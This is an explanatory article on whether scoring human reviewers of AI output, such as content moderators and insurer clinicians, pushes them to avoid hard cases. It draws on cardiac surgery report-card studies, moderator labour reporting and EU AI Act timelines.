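# Do human reviewers of AI avoid hard cases when their accuracy is scored?

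## What human reviewers of AI decide and how they are scored

Organisations that use AI systems to make or prepare decisions often employ reviewers to check the output and approve, correct or reject it. For example, a radiologist corrects a report that an AI tool drafted, a clinician working for an insurer reads a proposed denial of cover, and a content moderator looks at a post that software has flagged for removal.

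Many employers score their reviewers on how often they are right. A reviewer who knows this may check more carefully, but may also learn to avoid cases that are easy to get wrong, which tend to be the ones the organisation wanted a person to review in the first place. People in medicine have argued about this problem since about 1990, when New York State began to publish death rates after heart surgery. Most of the evidence still comes from medicine and other older professions, because hardly anyone has measured the effect on reviewers of AI.

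### Four choices

A moderator at an outsourcing firm might review posts that an AI system has marked as breaking a platform's rules. One post shows bodies in a street during a civil war, with a caption that could be a boast or a news report. The moderator can sign off (approve the AI's output as it stands), and the post comes down, or overturn the AI's decision and leave the post up. The moderator can also put off a verdict by refusing the case (skipping or declining it) or escalating it (passing it to another reviewer, usually a more senior one).

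*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, lists similar interventions: correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case and escalating a decision. The list doesn't include refusing, which many jobs do not allow. If the software requires a verdict on each post before showing the next, a moderator has three choices left, or two if no senior colleague takes escalations.

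Reviewers also choose among cases for reasons unrelated to a score. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred other approaches, such as making sure that borderline answers got a fair grade or concentrating on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. This was a design workshop, and no bonus or job depended on the grading. A moderator who drifts towards easy posts may therefore be tired rather than protecting a score.

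### Where the score comes from

To score a reviewer's accuracy, an organisation compares each decision with a reference verdict, the answer it treats as correct. Reference verdicts usually come from one of four sources, each with its own faults.

The simplest way to score reviewers is to have someone else check their decisions. *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), describes sending regular samples of past decisions to a peer or a dedicated quality team for a second review. The guide groups the mistakes this can find into action against an innocent post, failure to act on a harmful one, use of the wrong penalty or rule, and technical faults in which the reviewer decided correctly but something else went wrong. A single accuracy figure does not distinguish between these errors, although TSPA points out that their harm varies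 greatly. In its example, banning a user who has been inactive for years matters less than banning a large company that depends on the platform every day.

According to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a paper on measuring moderation, platforms typically report precision, the share of their enforcement actions that an expert audit finds correct. Precision leaves out harmful posts that stayed up, so a platform could improve its figure by acting only on blatant cases. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose an accuracy indicator and the method behind it, but doesn't define "accuracy". These measures apply to platforms, but a moderator's own score would also leave out harmful posts that stayed up if the employer audited only removals.

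Another method is to plant cases with known answers in the queue. Other sectors already do this under regulation, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) gives two examples. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto the live X-ray images that airport screeners watch. Clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples or face sanctions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that generative models write, defend and test, proposes testing that software's human reviewers the same way, by seeding faults and tracking the share that the reviewer catches, including when working without the machine's help.

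A seeded case only works if reviewers can't tell it from a real one. TSPA notes that this is hard to arrange in moderation when a reviewer would normally read through the user's history. People also behave differently when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues expect catch rates in such tests to overstate real performance. They found no published test of this kind for human reviewers at the companies that build the most capable AI models, although outside testers have planted failures to see what the automated monitors miss. At Anthropic, those monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of them. Some of the most consequential review work in the field therefore has no public catch rate that could show how reviewers respond to being tested, let alone scored.

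An employer can score moderators more cheaply by comparing their decisions with another answer to the same case. It can give one post to several moderators and treat the majority view as correct, or it can compare a moderator's decision with an AI system's. A former moderator in Nairobi, whom AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026) calls Vivian, said that even minor disagreements with automated quality assessments could affect bonuses, shifts and job security. By contrast, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* says that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing", so it compares the reviewer's override rate with the machine's error rate.

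If the AI is wrong on 4 posts in every 100, a moderator scored on agreement with it can reach 100% by approving all its decisions, leaving all four errors in place. A moderator who overturns four decisions will score well on the override measure, but they could be the wrong four. Neither figure measures accuracy well until somebody establishes the right answer for at least some of the posts.

Finally, an organisation can score decisions by what happens afterwards. In surgery, the outcome is whether the patient lives. In moderation, the most common later outcome is an appeal. Using appeals adds little work, since somebody has to decide them anyway, but they mostly expose wrongful removals, and the users who appeal are not typical of all users.

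### What employers do with it

The mildest use of a score is as feedback, where a second review can correct the mistake and show the reviewer where it was. TSPA warns that inspection alone cannot fix quality and that a vague or fast-changing policy may be the real cause of an error. In that case, the reviewer's low score partly reflects flaws in the policy.

Reviewers' pay and jobs often depend on their scores as well. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *My two years reporting on Big Tech's hidden scandal* (2025) draws on its interviews with around 100 moderators and other safety workers in 12 countries. For virtually all the moderators, pay varied with performance targets, and bonuses could reach a quarter of total salary. Several had lost their jobs for missing targets. Many thought the targets were attainable, while others found them unsustainable. The article discusses performance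 targets in general, so its findings cannot isolate the effect of accuracy scores.

Workers in Kenya told AlgorithmWatch that outsourcing firms track their tasks per hour, accuracy, error rates, decision speed and quality flags, and use these measures to decide shifts, bonuses, contract renewals and discipline. One moderator, Aman, who comes from Ethiopia's Tigray region, had to assess material from the war there. The system began flagging very ambiguous posts, and moderators had to make instant yes-or-no decisions on them. "This affected our reviewer competencies and bonuses," Aman said. By this account, the firm measured every decision as though all were equally hard, so a run of difficult posts reduced the moderator's income. The article relies on confidential accounts from workers and has no company records to check them against. It gives good reason to think that moderators have a motive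 to avoid hard posts, but nobody quoted in it describes skipping them or passing them on.

In a second current example, from American health insurance, the pressure falls on the companies, one level above the human reviewers. WISeR is a trial scheme in Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should cover certain treatments. According to *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the scheme starts on 1 January 2026 in six states and is due to run until the end of 2031. Technology alone may not issue a denial; a human clinician has to review it, according to a question-and-answer sheet on the website of Warren County, New Jersey. According to the same sheet, CMS audits the companies' decisions and uses the results in a quality score, inaccurate decisions reduce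 payment, and a company with a high rate of inaccuracy may lose its place in the scheme.

According to the National Law Review, CMS also takes back what it paid the company for a denial if the provider performs the treatment anyway and wins the appeal. CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology* says the agency measures timeliness too, so a company that delays difficult requests to protect its accuracy does worse on timeliness. These incentives all apply to companies, and how much they affect the clinician who reads the file depends on how each company manages its staff.

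Employers may also use scores to assign work, sending the hardest posts to the moderators with the best records. This makes sense, but it can lower those moderators' scores unless the scoring accounts for difficulty.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act is relevant to both reviewers' work and how they are scored. Article 14 requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, which the Act identifies as a serious potential threat to health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III lists some of these systems, including AI that monitors or evaluates workers. They are included because they may appreciably affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights, according to Recital 57 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 57*).

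The European Commission's *Employment* page gives examples of high-risk software. One is a scheduler that ranks workers on their performance and gives the best-ranked the most important shifts. The scheduler also lowers the priority of anyone who declines a "priority offer", which amounts to scoring refusals. Another is a tutoring platform that suspends tutors after three weeks of low ratings. Software that only gives employees feedback on voluntary training is not high-risk. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, makes the same distinction in its June summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, where routine, low-impact tools can be exempt from the high-risk category but AI that evaluates performance at work is included.

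An AI system that graded moderators and set their shifts would therefore count as high-risk, but a supervisor's spreadsheet of audit results would not, because it uses no AI. Annex III does not list content moderation, so the AI system that scores moderators can be high-risk even when the one they check is not.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems, which include those used in employment. The date for AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, is 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the same two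 dates.

### Report cards in medicine

A report card is a published or internal score of a professional's results. The best-known one began in 1989, when New York State's Department of Health started collecting data on every coronary bypass operation, a common form of heart surgery, because death rates differed widely between hospitals. To adjust for risk, it recorded how ill each patient was before surgery. A statistical model uses these records to predict how many of a surgeon's patients will die, and the department divides the actual deaths by that number. A surgeon with four deaths where the model predicts five has an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.8, which is better than expected. The department published results by hospital in December 1990 but wanted to withhold the surgeons' names. The newspaper *Newsday* sued under the state's freedom of information law, won, and printed the surgeons'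 figures a year later. Whether New York's surgeons then turned away the sickest patients is still in dispute.

Surgery is a useful but imperfect comparison for AI review. A surgeon's score is public and rests on an outcome that needs no interpretation, whereas a moderator's score is normally private and depends on someone's opinion. Surgeons can also usually decline to operate, while moderators may have to take every case in their queue.

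### Avoidance and useful triage

Passing on a hard case is often the right thing to do. Suppose our moderator would judge posts like the one from the civil war correctly six times in ten, and a senior colleague who grew up in the region would be right nine times in ten. Escalating ten such posts to the colleague prevents three wrong decisions on average, so a sensible employer would encourage it. If the posts instead go to another moderator who is also right six times in ten, the expected number of errors stays at four, the platform loses time, and the errors go on the second moderator's record instead of the first's. If the moderator skips the posts and the AI's decision stands by default, no person has reviewed them.

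Avoidance means refusing or escalating a case to protect one's score when nobody better placed will decide it. A moderator who sends a post to an expert is not avoiding it, even if the motive is to protect their score, because the expert is better placed to decide. A moderator who escalates a post because they wrongly believe a colleague knows more has made a mistake, but this isn't avoidance either, because they weren't trying to protect their score.

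Researchers can't tell from a log of escalations why a reviewer escalated a case or how skilled that reviewer is. If escalations rise after an employer introduces scoring, that is evidence of case selection, a change in which cases reviewers take. The change could be for better or worse, and researchers have to find out what happened to the escalated cases to know which.

Whether escalating a hard case is good triage or avoidance can depend on staffing. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, said in March that it would rely less on outside moderators and more on AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By November, its employees were describing "skeleton teams", some at half their former size, according to *Guardian* reporting relayed in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Meta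 disputes this account and says its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people. That figure is an average, while the employees' complaint is about posts that require nuanced judgment, especially in languages other than English. If the specialist who used to handle those posts has left, escalating them may have been good triage last year but may now send them to someone no better placed to decide, or to no one.

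There are three positions on how scoring affects the people being scored. The first is that it drives professionals away from hard cases, which harms the people who most need a skilled decision. The second is that it improves decisions, and that avoidance is real but small compared with the improvement. The third is that reviewers who cannot refuse cases instead change their verdicts to whichever answer is safest for their score.

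## The case that scoring drives professionals away from hard cases

People who believe that scoring drives professionals away from hard cases mostly point to heart medicine. *Mandatory reporting may restrict high-risk care* (Croasdale, 2005) quotes Mauro Moscucci, a doctor, as saying that publishing death rates ends up "biasing physicians against giving care to those who are the highest risk". A writer in Medical Economics, a magazine for doctors, accused New York's heart surgeons of "turning away needy patients" to manipulate their ratings. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) still lists the avoidance of high-risk cases among the possible drawbacks of publication, though it also notes modest gains in some outcomes.

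Scoring could influence even doctors who care about their patients, because many of these decisions are close calls. An operation might save a very sick patient or kill them sooner, so a surgeon who is nervous about a score can usually find a respectable medical reason to say no. In HealthDay's *Some Doctors Avoid Heart Procedure for Risky Patients*, the cardiologist Craig Narins said that no physician would openly refuse a patient for the sake of appearances, but that the score "may, in the back of their mind, enter into the decision-making process".

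New York's risk adjustment gives surgeons credit for taking sicker patients. Critics say this weakens the motive to refuse such patients but can't remove it.

### Why risk adjustment leaves a motive

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives the fullest version of this argument. It starts with doctors' private information, since a doctor who examines a patient usually learns things that the database doesn't record. The database may show that the patient has diabetes, but not how severe or complicated it is.

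Suppose a surgeon has 190 patients whose risk of death the model correctly puts at 3% each. The model predicts 5.7 deaths among them, and on average 5.7 die. Ten more patients have a recorded risk of 5%, but the surgeon can see that they are frail and their real risk is about 15%. The model predicts 0.5 deaths among these ten, while the surgeon should expect 1.5. If the surgeon operates on all 200, an average of 7.2 die against a predicted 6.2, an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.16. Turning the ten away lowers the ratio to 1.0, even though the surgeon is no more skilled.

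A patient whose recorded and real risks are both 15% would not worsen the ratio on average. Someone protecting the ratio would avoid patients who look worse in person than on paper, and the department can't identify those patients from its records because the records don't show the extra risk.

Dranove and colleagues add that weak surgeons have a reason to avoid sick patients even if the records are complete. Skill probably matters most in difficult operations, so a mediocre surgeon who operates only on healthy patients will get almost the same results as an excellent one, and their report cards will be hard to tell apart.

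Bad luck can also hurt a surgeon's score, especially with high-risk patients. The variance of the outcome is about 16 times as large for a patient with a 20% risk of dying as for one with a 1% risk (0.2 × 0.8 against 0.01 × 0.99). Under a perfectly fair model, luck would even out over thousands of operations, but surgeons don't do that many. Zhang (2011), in *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?*, notes that New York published a surgeon's results once they had done 200 operations in three years. At a 3% death rate, a surgeon would expect six deaths in 200 operations, and two more from bad luck would raise the ratio of actual to expected deaths by a third. The state could also review surgeons with very high rates and ask them to stop operating for a time. Bad luck can ruin a surgeon's reputation, while good luck improves it only a little, so a cautious surgeon will prefer patients whose outcomes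 are easier to predict.

### Counting the patients who never had surgery

Early studies of New York's report cards found that fewer patients were dying after bypass surgery. Dranove and colleagues argued that this could not show whether the report cards had improved care, because surgeons help decide which patients have the surgery.

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients who could have the operation, 80 are fairly healthy and have a 2% risk of dying if they have it. The other 20 are very ill, with a 10% risk of dying with surgery and a 20% risk without it. If surgeons operate on everyone, 3.6 patients die on average, a death rate of 3.6%. If surgeons refuse the 20 sickest, the published death rate after surgery falls to 2%, but average total deaths rise to 5.6 because four of the refused patients die. Risk adjustment fixes this only if the model accounts for what made those 20 patients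 sicker.

To avoid the problem, researchers have to follow everyone who might have needed the operation, starting from an event that surgeons can't influence. Dranove and colleagues chose heart attacks. Patients who don't die immediately nearly always go to hospital, however local surgeons respond to being scored. Heart attacks are also a common route to bypass surgery. In 1994, 16% of older heart attack patients had the operation within a year.

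The economists used Medicare records for about 1.8 million older people who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994, and for almost a million who had bypass surgery. From the change in New York and Pennsylvania, which both introduced report cards in the early 1990s, they subtracted the change in other states over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of national trends such as better drugs. They ran the analysis with two starting dates for New York, 1991 and 1993, because it published hospitals' results before surgeons'.

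The researchers measured how ill patients already were by the cost of their hospital care in the year before treatment. Between 1990 and 1994, this cost rose by 8.5% among heart attack patients in New York and Pennsylvania and by 9.4% elsewhere, so the underlying population had changed in much the same way. Among bypass patients, it fell by 7% in the two states, from $4,850 to $4,511, and barely changed in the rest of the country. In the full statistical models, which also used days in hospital, the relative fall in illness severity was about 4% to 5%.

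Surgeons in the two states were therefore operating on healthier people. This could have been an improvement if they had previously been operating on patients who were too ill to benefit. To find out, Dranove and colleagues followed patients for the year after their heart attack. They counted the 29% who had been in hospital during the year before it as sicker, and the rest as healthier. They also tracked the main alternative to bypass surgery, angioplasty, in which a cardiologist opens the blocked artery with a balloon on a thin tube.

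| Change linked to report cards, within a year | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Had bypass surgery | up 0.8 to 1.4 points | about zero |
| Had angioplasty | down 1.0 to 1.7 points, but not statistically significant | down 1.5 to 1.7 points |
| Returned to hospital with heart failure | down 0.2 points | up 2.1 points |
| Returned with another heart attack | little change | up 0.4 points |
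| Died | no significant change | up 0.35 to 0.8 points, significant in one of two estimates |
| Hospital spending | up about 3% | up 5% to 6% |

Points are percentage points, and the ranges come from the two starting dates. Healthier patients had more bypass operations and gained little from them. Sicker patients had fewer angioplasties and did worse, and their care cost more. In both groups, fewer patients had any of these procedures within a day of arriving. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in their first years.

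When they repeated the analysis on bypass patients alone, as earlier researchers had done, the one-year death rate appeared to fall by about one percentage point. The same Medicare records make report cards look like a success or a failure, depending on whether patients who missed out on surgery are counted. This is the main reason to take the paper seriously, and a reason for caution about studies that found no avoidance, such as the Duke University work that California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* describes.

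The paper's main comparison, which is national, does not support the claim that surgeons turned the sickest patients away. In that comparison, sicker heart attack patients had bypass surgery about as often as before, and the extra operations all went to healthier patients. The sicker patients' bypass rate fell clearly, by about one percentage point, only when the economists compared New York and Pennsylvania with neighbouring New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland.

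The harm also looks too large for the missing procedures to explain. Among sicker patients, the angioplasty rate fell by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points, but the rate of readmission for heart failure rose by 2.1 points. Even if every missing angioplasty had led to a readmission, that wouldn't account for the whole increase. Dranove and colleagues attribute the rest to delays and to changes in care that they couldn't observe. The results of the comparison with neighbouring states are easier to believe, since they show the combined rate of bypass and angioplasty among sicker patients falling by about three points and heart failure readmissions rising by 1.5 points.

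Past hospital spending is a crude measure of illness because about 70% of heart attack patients had none in the previous year, so it can't show which of them were sicker. The study also covers at most four years of report cards. Its authors warn that the long-run benefits could outweigh the early harm as weak surgeons leave the field and others improve.

Some of the case selection may have been useful. After the report cards, teaching hospitals in the two states treated more of the severely ill heart attack patients, and each hospital's patients became more alike. Dranove and colleagues read this as better matching of patients to hospitals. Wang, Hockenberry and colleagues (2010), in *Do Bad Report Cards Have Consequences?*, object that Dranove and colleagues inferred this without using the hospitals' and surgeons' actual ratings. In Wang and Hockenberry's Pennsylvania data for 1998 to 2005,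 poorly rated surgeons lost patients at every level of severity, so there was no sign that the sickest in particular were finding better surgeons.

### Scoring the hospital or the surgeon

New York published its hospitals' results a year before *Newsday* printed the results for individual surgeons. Zhang used the gap to examine whether scoring hospitals and scoring surgeons have opposite effects.

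When only the hospital is scored, everyone in it benefits if the best surgeon takes the riskiest patient. Scoring surgeons individually gives the best surgeon a reason to refuse that patient. But weaker surgeons might be the most eager to refuse, which would leave more of the risky patients with their stronger colleagues.

Zhang studied 10,282 bypass operations in 31 New York hospitals between 1986 and 1993. All the patients had arrived through the emergency department with a heart attack, so few of them would have chosen their surgeon. Zhang classed 31% as risky because they also had heart failure, an irregular heartbeat or valve disease, and checked whether these patients got better surgeons than other patients in the same hospital. Zhang measured surgeons' quality by their risk-adjusted death rates for 1989 to 1991.

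Across the state, neither kind of score made a detectable difference. In Manhattan and Brooklyn, which Zhang treats as one market, risky patients began to get better surgeons after the hospital scores appeared. Their surgeons' death rates fell by about 0.2 points relative to those of other patients' surgeons in the same hospital. Much of this came from the very best surgeons taking on more of the risky patients. The gain disappeared after the surgeons' own scores came out.

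Zhang attributes this to competition. Manhattan hospitals had more rivals than hospitals anywhere else in the state, so a surgeon there could lose more patients because of a bad score. Among the hospitals under the most pressure, those with more competition also improved more after hospitals were scored.

If this is right, it is avoidance in the strict sense, because risky patients went to surgeons less suited to treat them. But the effect is small, and Zhang found it in one city's market after finding nothing statewide. A search across enough regions will eventually turn up an apparent effect by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the sorting improved and then worsened, in the order the theory predicts. The result would still need repeating elsewhere before an employer relied on it.

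### What doctors admit to

Hospital records show which patients had surgery, but not why. Surveys of doctors give better evidence of motive, but they have their own problems.

For the best-known survey, published in 1996, Schneider and Epstein contacted a random half of Pennsylvania's cardiologists and heart surgeons. Sixty-three percent of the surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients who needed a bypass. Fifty-nine percent of the cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients. The cardiologists' answers are more valuable because the cardiologists were describing other people's behaviour and had less reason to distort it.

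People who cite these figures tend to overstate them. Dranove and colleagues write that 63% of surgeons "accepted only healthier candidates", which is a much stronger claim than that they were less willing to accept sicker ones. A less willing surgeon could still operate on nearly everyone who is referred.

Nine years later, Narins and colleagues (2005) surveyed cardiologists in New York, which also publishes death rates after angioplasty. For *The influence of public reporting of outcome data on medical decision making*, they sent an anonymous questionnaire to all 186 cardiologists in the state's latest report and got 120 replies. According to the response table in American Medical News (2005), 79% agreed or strongly agreed that publication influenced their decisions on whether to treat critically ill patients with a high expected death rate. Only 13% thought death rates were an accurate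 measure of a doctor's quality.

Even if all 66 who didn't reply would have disagreed, about half of the cardiologists in the report would still have admitted to some influence, which is a large share for an unflattering admission. But these doctors plainly disliked the report cards, and saying that the scores hurt patients is a good way to argue against them. The question also asked about influence rather than refusals, so a cardiologist who hesitated but went ahead could honestly have agreed.

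A third figure comes from a paper by the physicians Rachel Werner and David Asch, quoted on the Healthcare Economist blog. In New York, 67% of heart surgeons had refused at least one patient in the previous year whom they considered high-risk. Surgeons everywhere refuse some patients for good reasons, so without a figure from before the report cards, or from a state without them, we can't tell how many of these refusals were related to scoring.

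### Race as a guess at risk

Doctors' private beliefs about a patient's risk can affect who gets treated even when those beliefs are wrong. In *Racial profiling*, Werner, Asch and Polsky (2005) reasoned that doctors who believe patients from racial and ethnic minorities are more likely to do badly may avoid those patients to protect their scores, and that this would add to any existing prejudice. Such doctors would be using race to guess at risks that the risk model leaves out.

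Werner and colleagues compared how often white and minority patients in New York had bypass surgery and other heart procedures. According to Zhang, they found that the racial gap in bypass surgery widened after the state published its report cards. The patients who lost out were not necessarily sicker. If surgeons avoid people who merely resemble their idea of a hard case, even a risk model that measures illness perfectly will not protect those people unless surgeons trust it.

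### Angioplasty with and without report cards

Critics had a few years of data on bypass surgery from two states. They have more evidence on angioplasty, because they can compare states that publish the results with neighbouring states that don't.

In an early study, *Public reporting and case selection for percutaneous coronary interventions*, Moscucci and colleagues (2005) used two large databases to compare angioplasty patients in New York with those in Michigan, which did not publish results. They concluded that New York's cardiologists were avoiding high-risk cases. But the databases left out patients who were refused angioplasty, the problem that Dranove and colleagues had tried to solve. New York's patients might have been healthier because doctors there did more angioplasties on mild cases.

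In a later study, *Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes*, Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues (2012) started with heart attack patients instead. They studied almost 98,000 Medicare patients admitted between 2002 and 2010. About half were in New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, which publish results, and half were in seven nearby states that don't. In 2010, 37.7% of patients in the publishing states had angioplasty, compared with 42.7% in the others, according to NEJM Clinician. The gap was widest for patients with a completely blocked artery, the type of heart attack that usually needs the most urgent treatment.

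Despite this, HealthDay's *PCI Used Less in States With Public Reporting of Outcomes* reported that overall death rates were the same in both groups of states. The missing procedures may have been ones that would have helped some patients and harmed others, or many may have been pointless. In a commentary quoted in *Public Reporting Reduces PCI Rates in AMI Patients*, Moscucci suggested that some procedures that doctors consider appropriate "might not result in added benefit in selected patients". If so, the scores changed which cases doctors took without making patients worse off, and it is unfair to call all of that change "avoidance".

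Waldo, McCabe and colleagues (2015), in *Association between public reporting of outcomes with procedural management and mortality*, used a national sample of hospital stays to compare Massachusetts and New York, which published outcomes, with states that did not. *Unintended Consequences of Public Reporting of Procedure Outcomes*, a summary for clinicians, gives the odds of having angioplasty in Massachusetts and New York as 0.81 times those in the other states for all heart attack patients, 0.75 times for those over 65 and 0.58 times for those with cardiac arrest or cardiogenic shock, a state in which the heart suddenly cannot pump enough blood. If half of the patients in that last group had angioplasty in the other states, about 37% would have had it in Massachusetts and New York.

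This pattern is some of the best evidence for the position. The gap in angioplasty rates grows with the patient's risk, as it would if doctors were worried about deaths on their record. If doctors in those two states just liked angioplasty less, the gap should be similar for all patients. Bypass rates were about the same, so surgery did not make up the difference. In Waldo and colleagues' data, 6% of heart attack patients died in hospital in the publishing states and 5% in the others, which is less reassuring than what Joynt and colleagues found. But comparing states at one time can't rule out other differences between them, such as how ill patients are when they arrive.

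Doctors treating shock also seem more cautious with other devices. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* found that patients in shock were less likely to get a mechanical heart pump in states that publish outcomes. Patients in those states were also more likely to die in hospital, but the difference was not significant among those whose shock followed a heart attack.

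The effect should be strongest among professionals or hospitals that a score has already hurt. Massachusetts publicly identifies outliers, hospitals whose results stand out from the rest. *Impact of public reporting and outlier status identification on percutaneous coronary intervention* (McCabe et al., 2013) found that after the state named a hospital as an outlier, its angioplasty patients had a lower predicted risk of death than those at other hospitals. Predicted risk also fell across Massachusetts by about half a percentage point after reporting began, a relative drop of 37%.

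Predicted risk is calculated from what hospitals record about their patients, so these doctors were avoiding people whose risk the model would have adjusted for. Private information can't explain that, and neither can upcoding, which would have raised predicted risk. Fear of bad luck can explain it, as can distrust of the model, which most of the cardiologists in Narins's survey shared. Giving the model better data therefore might not be enough to bring doctors back to the hardest cases.

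The doctors may not have made all of these choices. Ambulance crews and referring physicians may direct very sick patients elsewhere once a hospital has a bad reputation. But Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004) found in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets* that New York hospitals with poor bypass results lost relatively healthy patients. If patients in Massachusetts behaved the same way, those who remained at such hospitals should have been sicker, which makes it more likely that the hospitals themselves became choosier.

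### What reviewers of AI have in common with surgeons

There seems to be no comparable study of people who review AI output, so the argument that they avoid hard cases rests on how closely their situation resembles a surgeon's. In some respects, reviewers seem to have a stronger motive than surgeons to avoid hard cases.

A content moderator has plenty of information that the scoring system lacks. For example, someone who speaks the language of a post can see that its caption is ambiguous, while the system may record only that the AI flagged it for violence. Many employers may not adjust scores for difficulty at all. Their moderators can gain by skipping anything that looks difficult, whereas a surgeon in New York has to find patients whom the model misjudges. Suppose a tenth of a moderator's posts are hard, and the moderator gets 60% of those and 98% of the rest right. Skipping every hard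 post would raise the moderator's overall score from 94.2% to 98%.

Luck matters at least as much. If a quality team checks 50 decisions a month, a moderator who is right 95% of the time will score 92% or lower in about one month out of four. A moderator whose bonus depends on the score therefore has reason to prefer posts with predictable answers. Weak moderators can also score about as well as strong ones by choosing easy posts, which nearly everyone gets right.

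Language could matter in content moderation as race did in the bypass studies. Moderators who have lost marks on posts in one dialect, or about one war, might start to skip similar posts, and the people who write them would then get less human review than others. This is a guess based on the medical evidence, and nobody has shown that it happens.

The largest difference is that surgeons can refuse cases, while moderators may not be able to. Where moderators can't skip or escalate, the medical studies offer little evidence of what they will do. Refusal may also have different consequences, since a patient whom a surgeon turns away may find another surgeon or get drugs instead, while a skipped post may get no human decision.

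Some critics of report cards would keep the scores private, as moderators' scores usually are. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Publicly reporting quality information may inadvertently reduce, rather than improve, care quality*, a US government summary of Werner's work, suggests that showing results only to the doctors themselves might encourage them to improve without giving them a reason to avoid risky patients. That would apply to moderators whose scores are only feedback, but not to those whose employers use the scores to set pay and renew contracts, because what worries these moderators is their employer seeing a low score.

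Zhang's result suggests a different remedy, which is to score the team. Moderators who share a score have a reason to pass a difficult post to whoever is best at it, and that colleague has less reason to refuse it. There is little evidence for this, even in surgery, but an employer could test it cheaply by giving some teams a shared score and scoring the members of other teams individually.

Such a test would be easier to run in moderation than in medicine. Dranove and colleagues had to track heart attack patients to find those who never reached a surgeon, whereas a platform can log every post its AI flags, including those that moderators skip. Experts could then judge a random sample from the whole log. If they sampled only the posts that moderators had decided, they would repeat the mistake of the early bypass studies, and accuracy would seem to rise as moderators skipped the hard posts.

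## The case that scoring improves decisions and avoidance is small

Supporters of scoring can accept that a score gives people a reason to avoid hard cases and still doubt that many act on it. Most surgeons want their patients to live whether or not anyone publishes the results, and plenty of moderators care about getting a post right. But they often don't know how well they are doing. A surgeon who loses 4% of patients can't tell from that figure whether colleagues would have lost fewer of the same people, and a moderator who never hears about mistakes will probably repeat them. On this view, scoring shows people where they fall short and so improves their decisions on all their cases, while avoidance affects only a few.

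Supporters also argue that fears of avoidance rest more on what doctors say than on what they do. In 2000, before anyone had published British heart surgeons' death rates, the television programme Newsnight surveyed the surgeons. *Has the publication of cardiac surgery outcome data been associated with changes* (Bridgewater, Grayson and colleagues, 2007) reports that 80% favoured publication but 90% thought surgeons were already avoiding high-risk cases in anticipation of it, though the survey recorded only opinions about colleagues and did not count patients.

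Some surveys are harder to dismiss. Leivaditis and colleagues call risk aversion the most consistently documented side effect of publishing surgeons' results. They cite a survey that asked New York heart surgeons about two equally risky patients, one who needed a bypass and one with a torn aorta, an operation whose results the state did not publish. Two-thirds of the surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on the bypass patient. Sixty-seven percent of New York heart surgeons had refused a high-risk patient in the previous year, and Bridgewater and colleagues say public reporting was the main reason. But that 67% would include a surgeon who operated on 100 people and turned one away. The answers are consistent with a lot of avoidance or very little, and finding out which requires patient records.

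### New York's falling death rate

The best-known result in favour of scoring also comes from New York. In *The Decline in Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Surgery Mortality*, Hannan, Kumar and colleagues (1995) studied all 57,187 patients who had a bypass and no other heart operation there between 1989 and 1992. The risk-adjusted death rate fell by 41% over those four years. Bridgewater and colleagues also cite a report that the number of high-risk patients having the operation rose by 73% in the first three years that surgeons were scored. If both figures are right, New York's surgeons operated on more high-risk patients while the overall risk-adjusted death rate fell.

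Critics have several other explanations for the fall in New York's death rate. Better recording of patients' illnesses would lower an adjusted death rate without saving anyone. Deaths might also have been falling everywhere, so *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* compared New York's results with those of Massachusetts, which had no such reporting. Bridgewater and colleagues say that researchers have found similar falls in states that did not routinely collect and report results. Critics also suspected that some of New York's sickest patients had gone to other states for surgery.

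Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) examined deaths and access to surgery among elderly patients in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*. According to California Healthline, they found that New York's results improved significantly faster than the national average immediately after the programme began, and concluded that it could improve results "while maintaining access to care". New York was therefore not merely following a national trend, though this doesn't explain why some states without scores did about as well.

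The study also stops at the end of 1992, only a year after the first surgeons' scores came out, so it is better evidence about scoring hospitals than about scoring individuals. Dranove and colleagues followed heart attack patients for two years longer and reached the opposite conclusion about patients' welfare.

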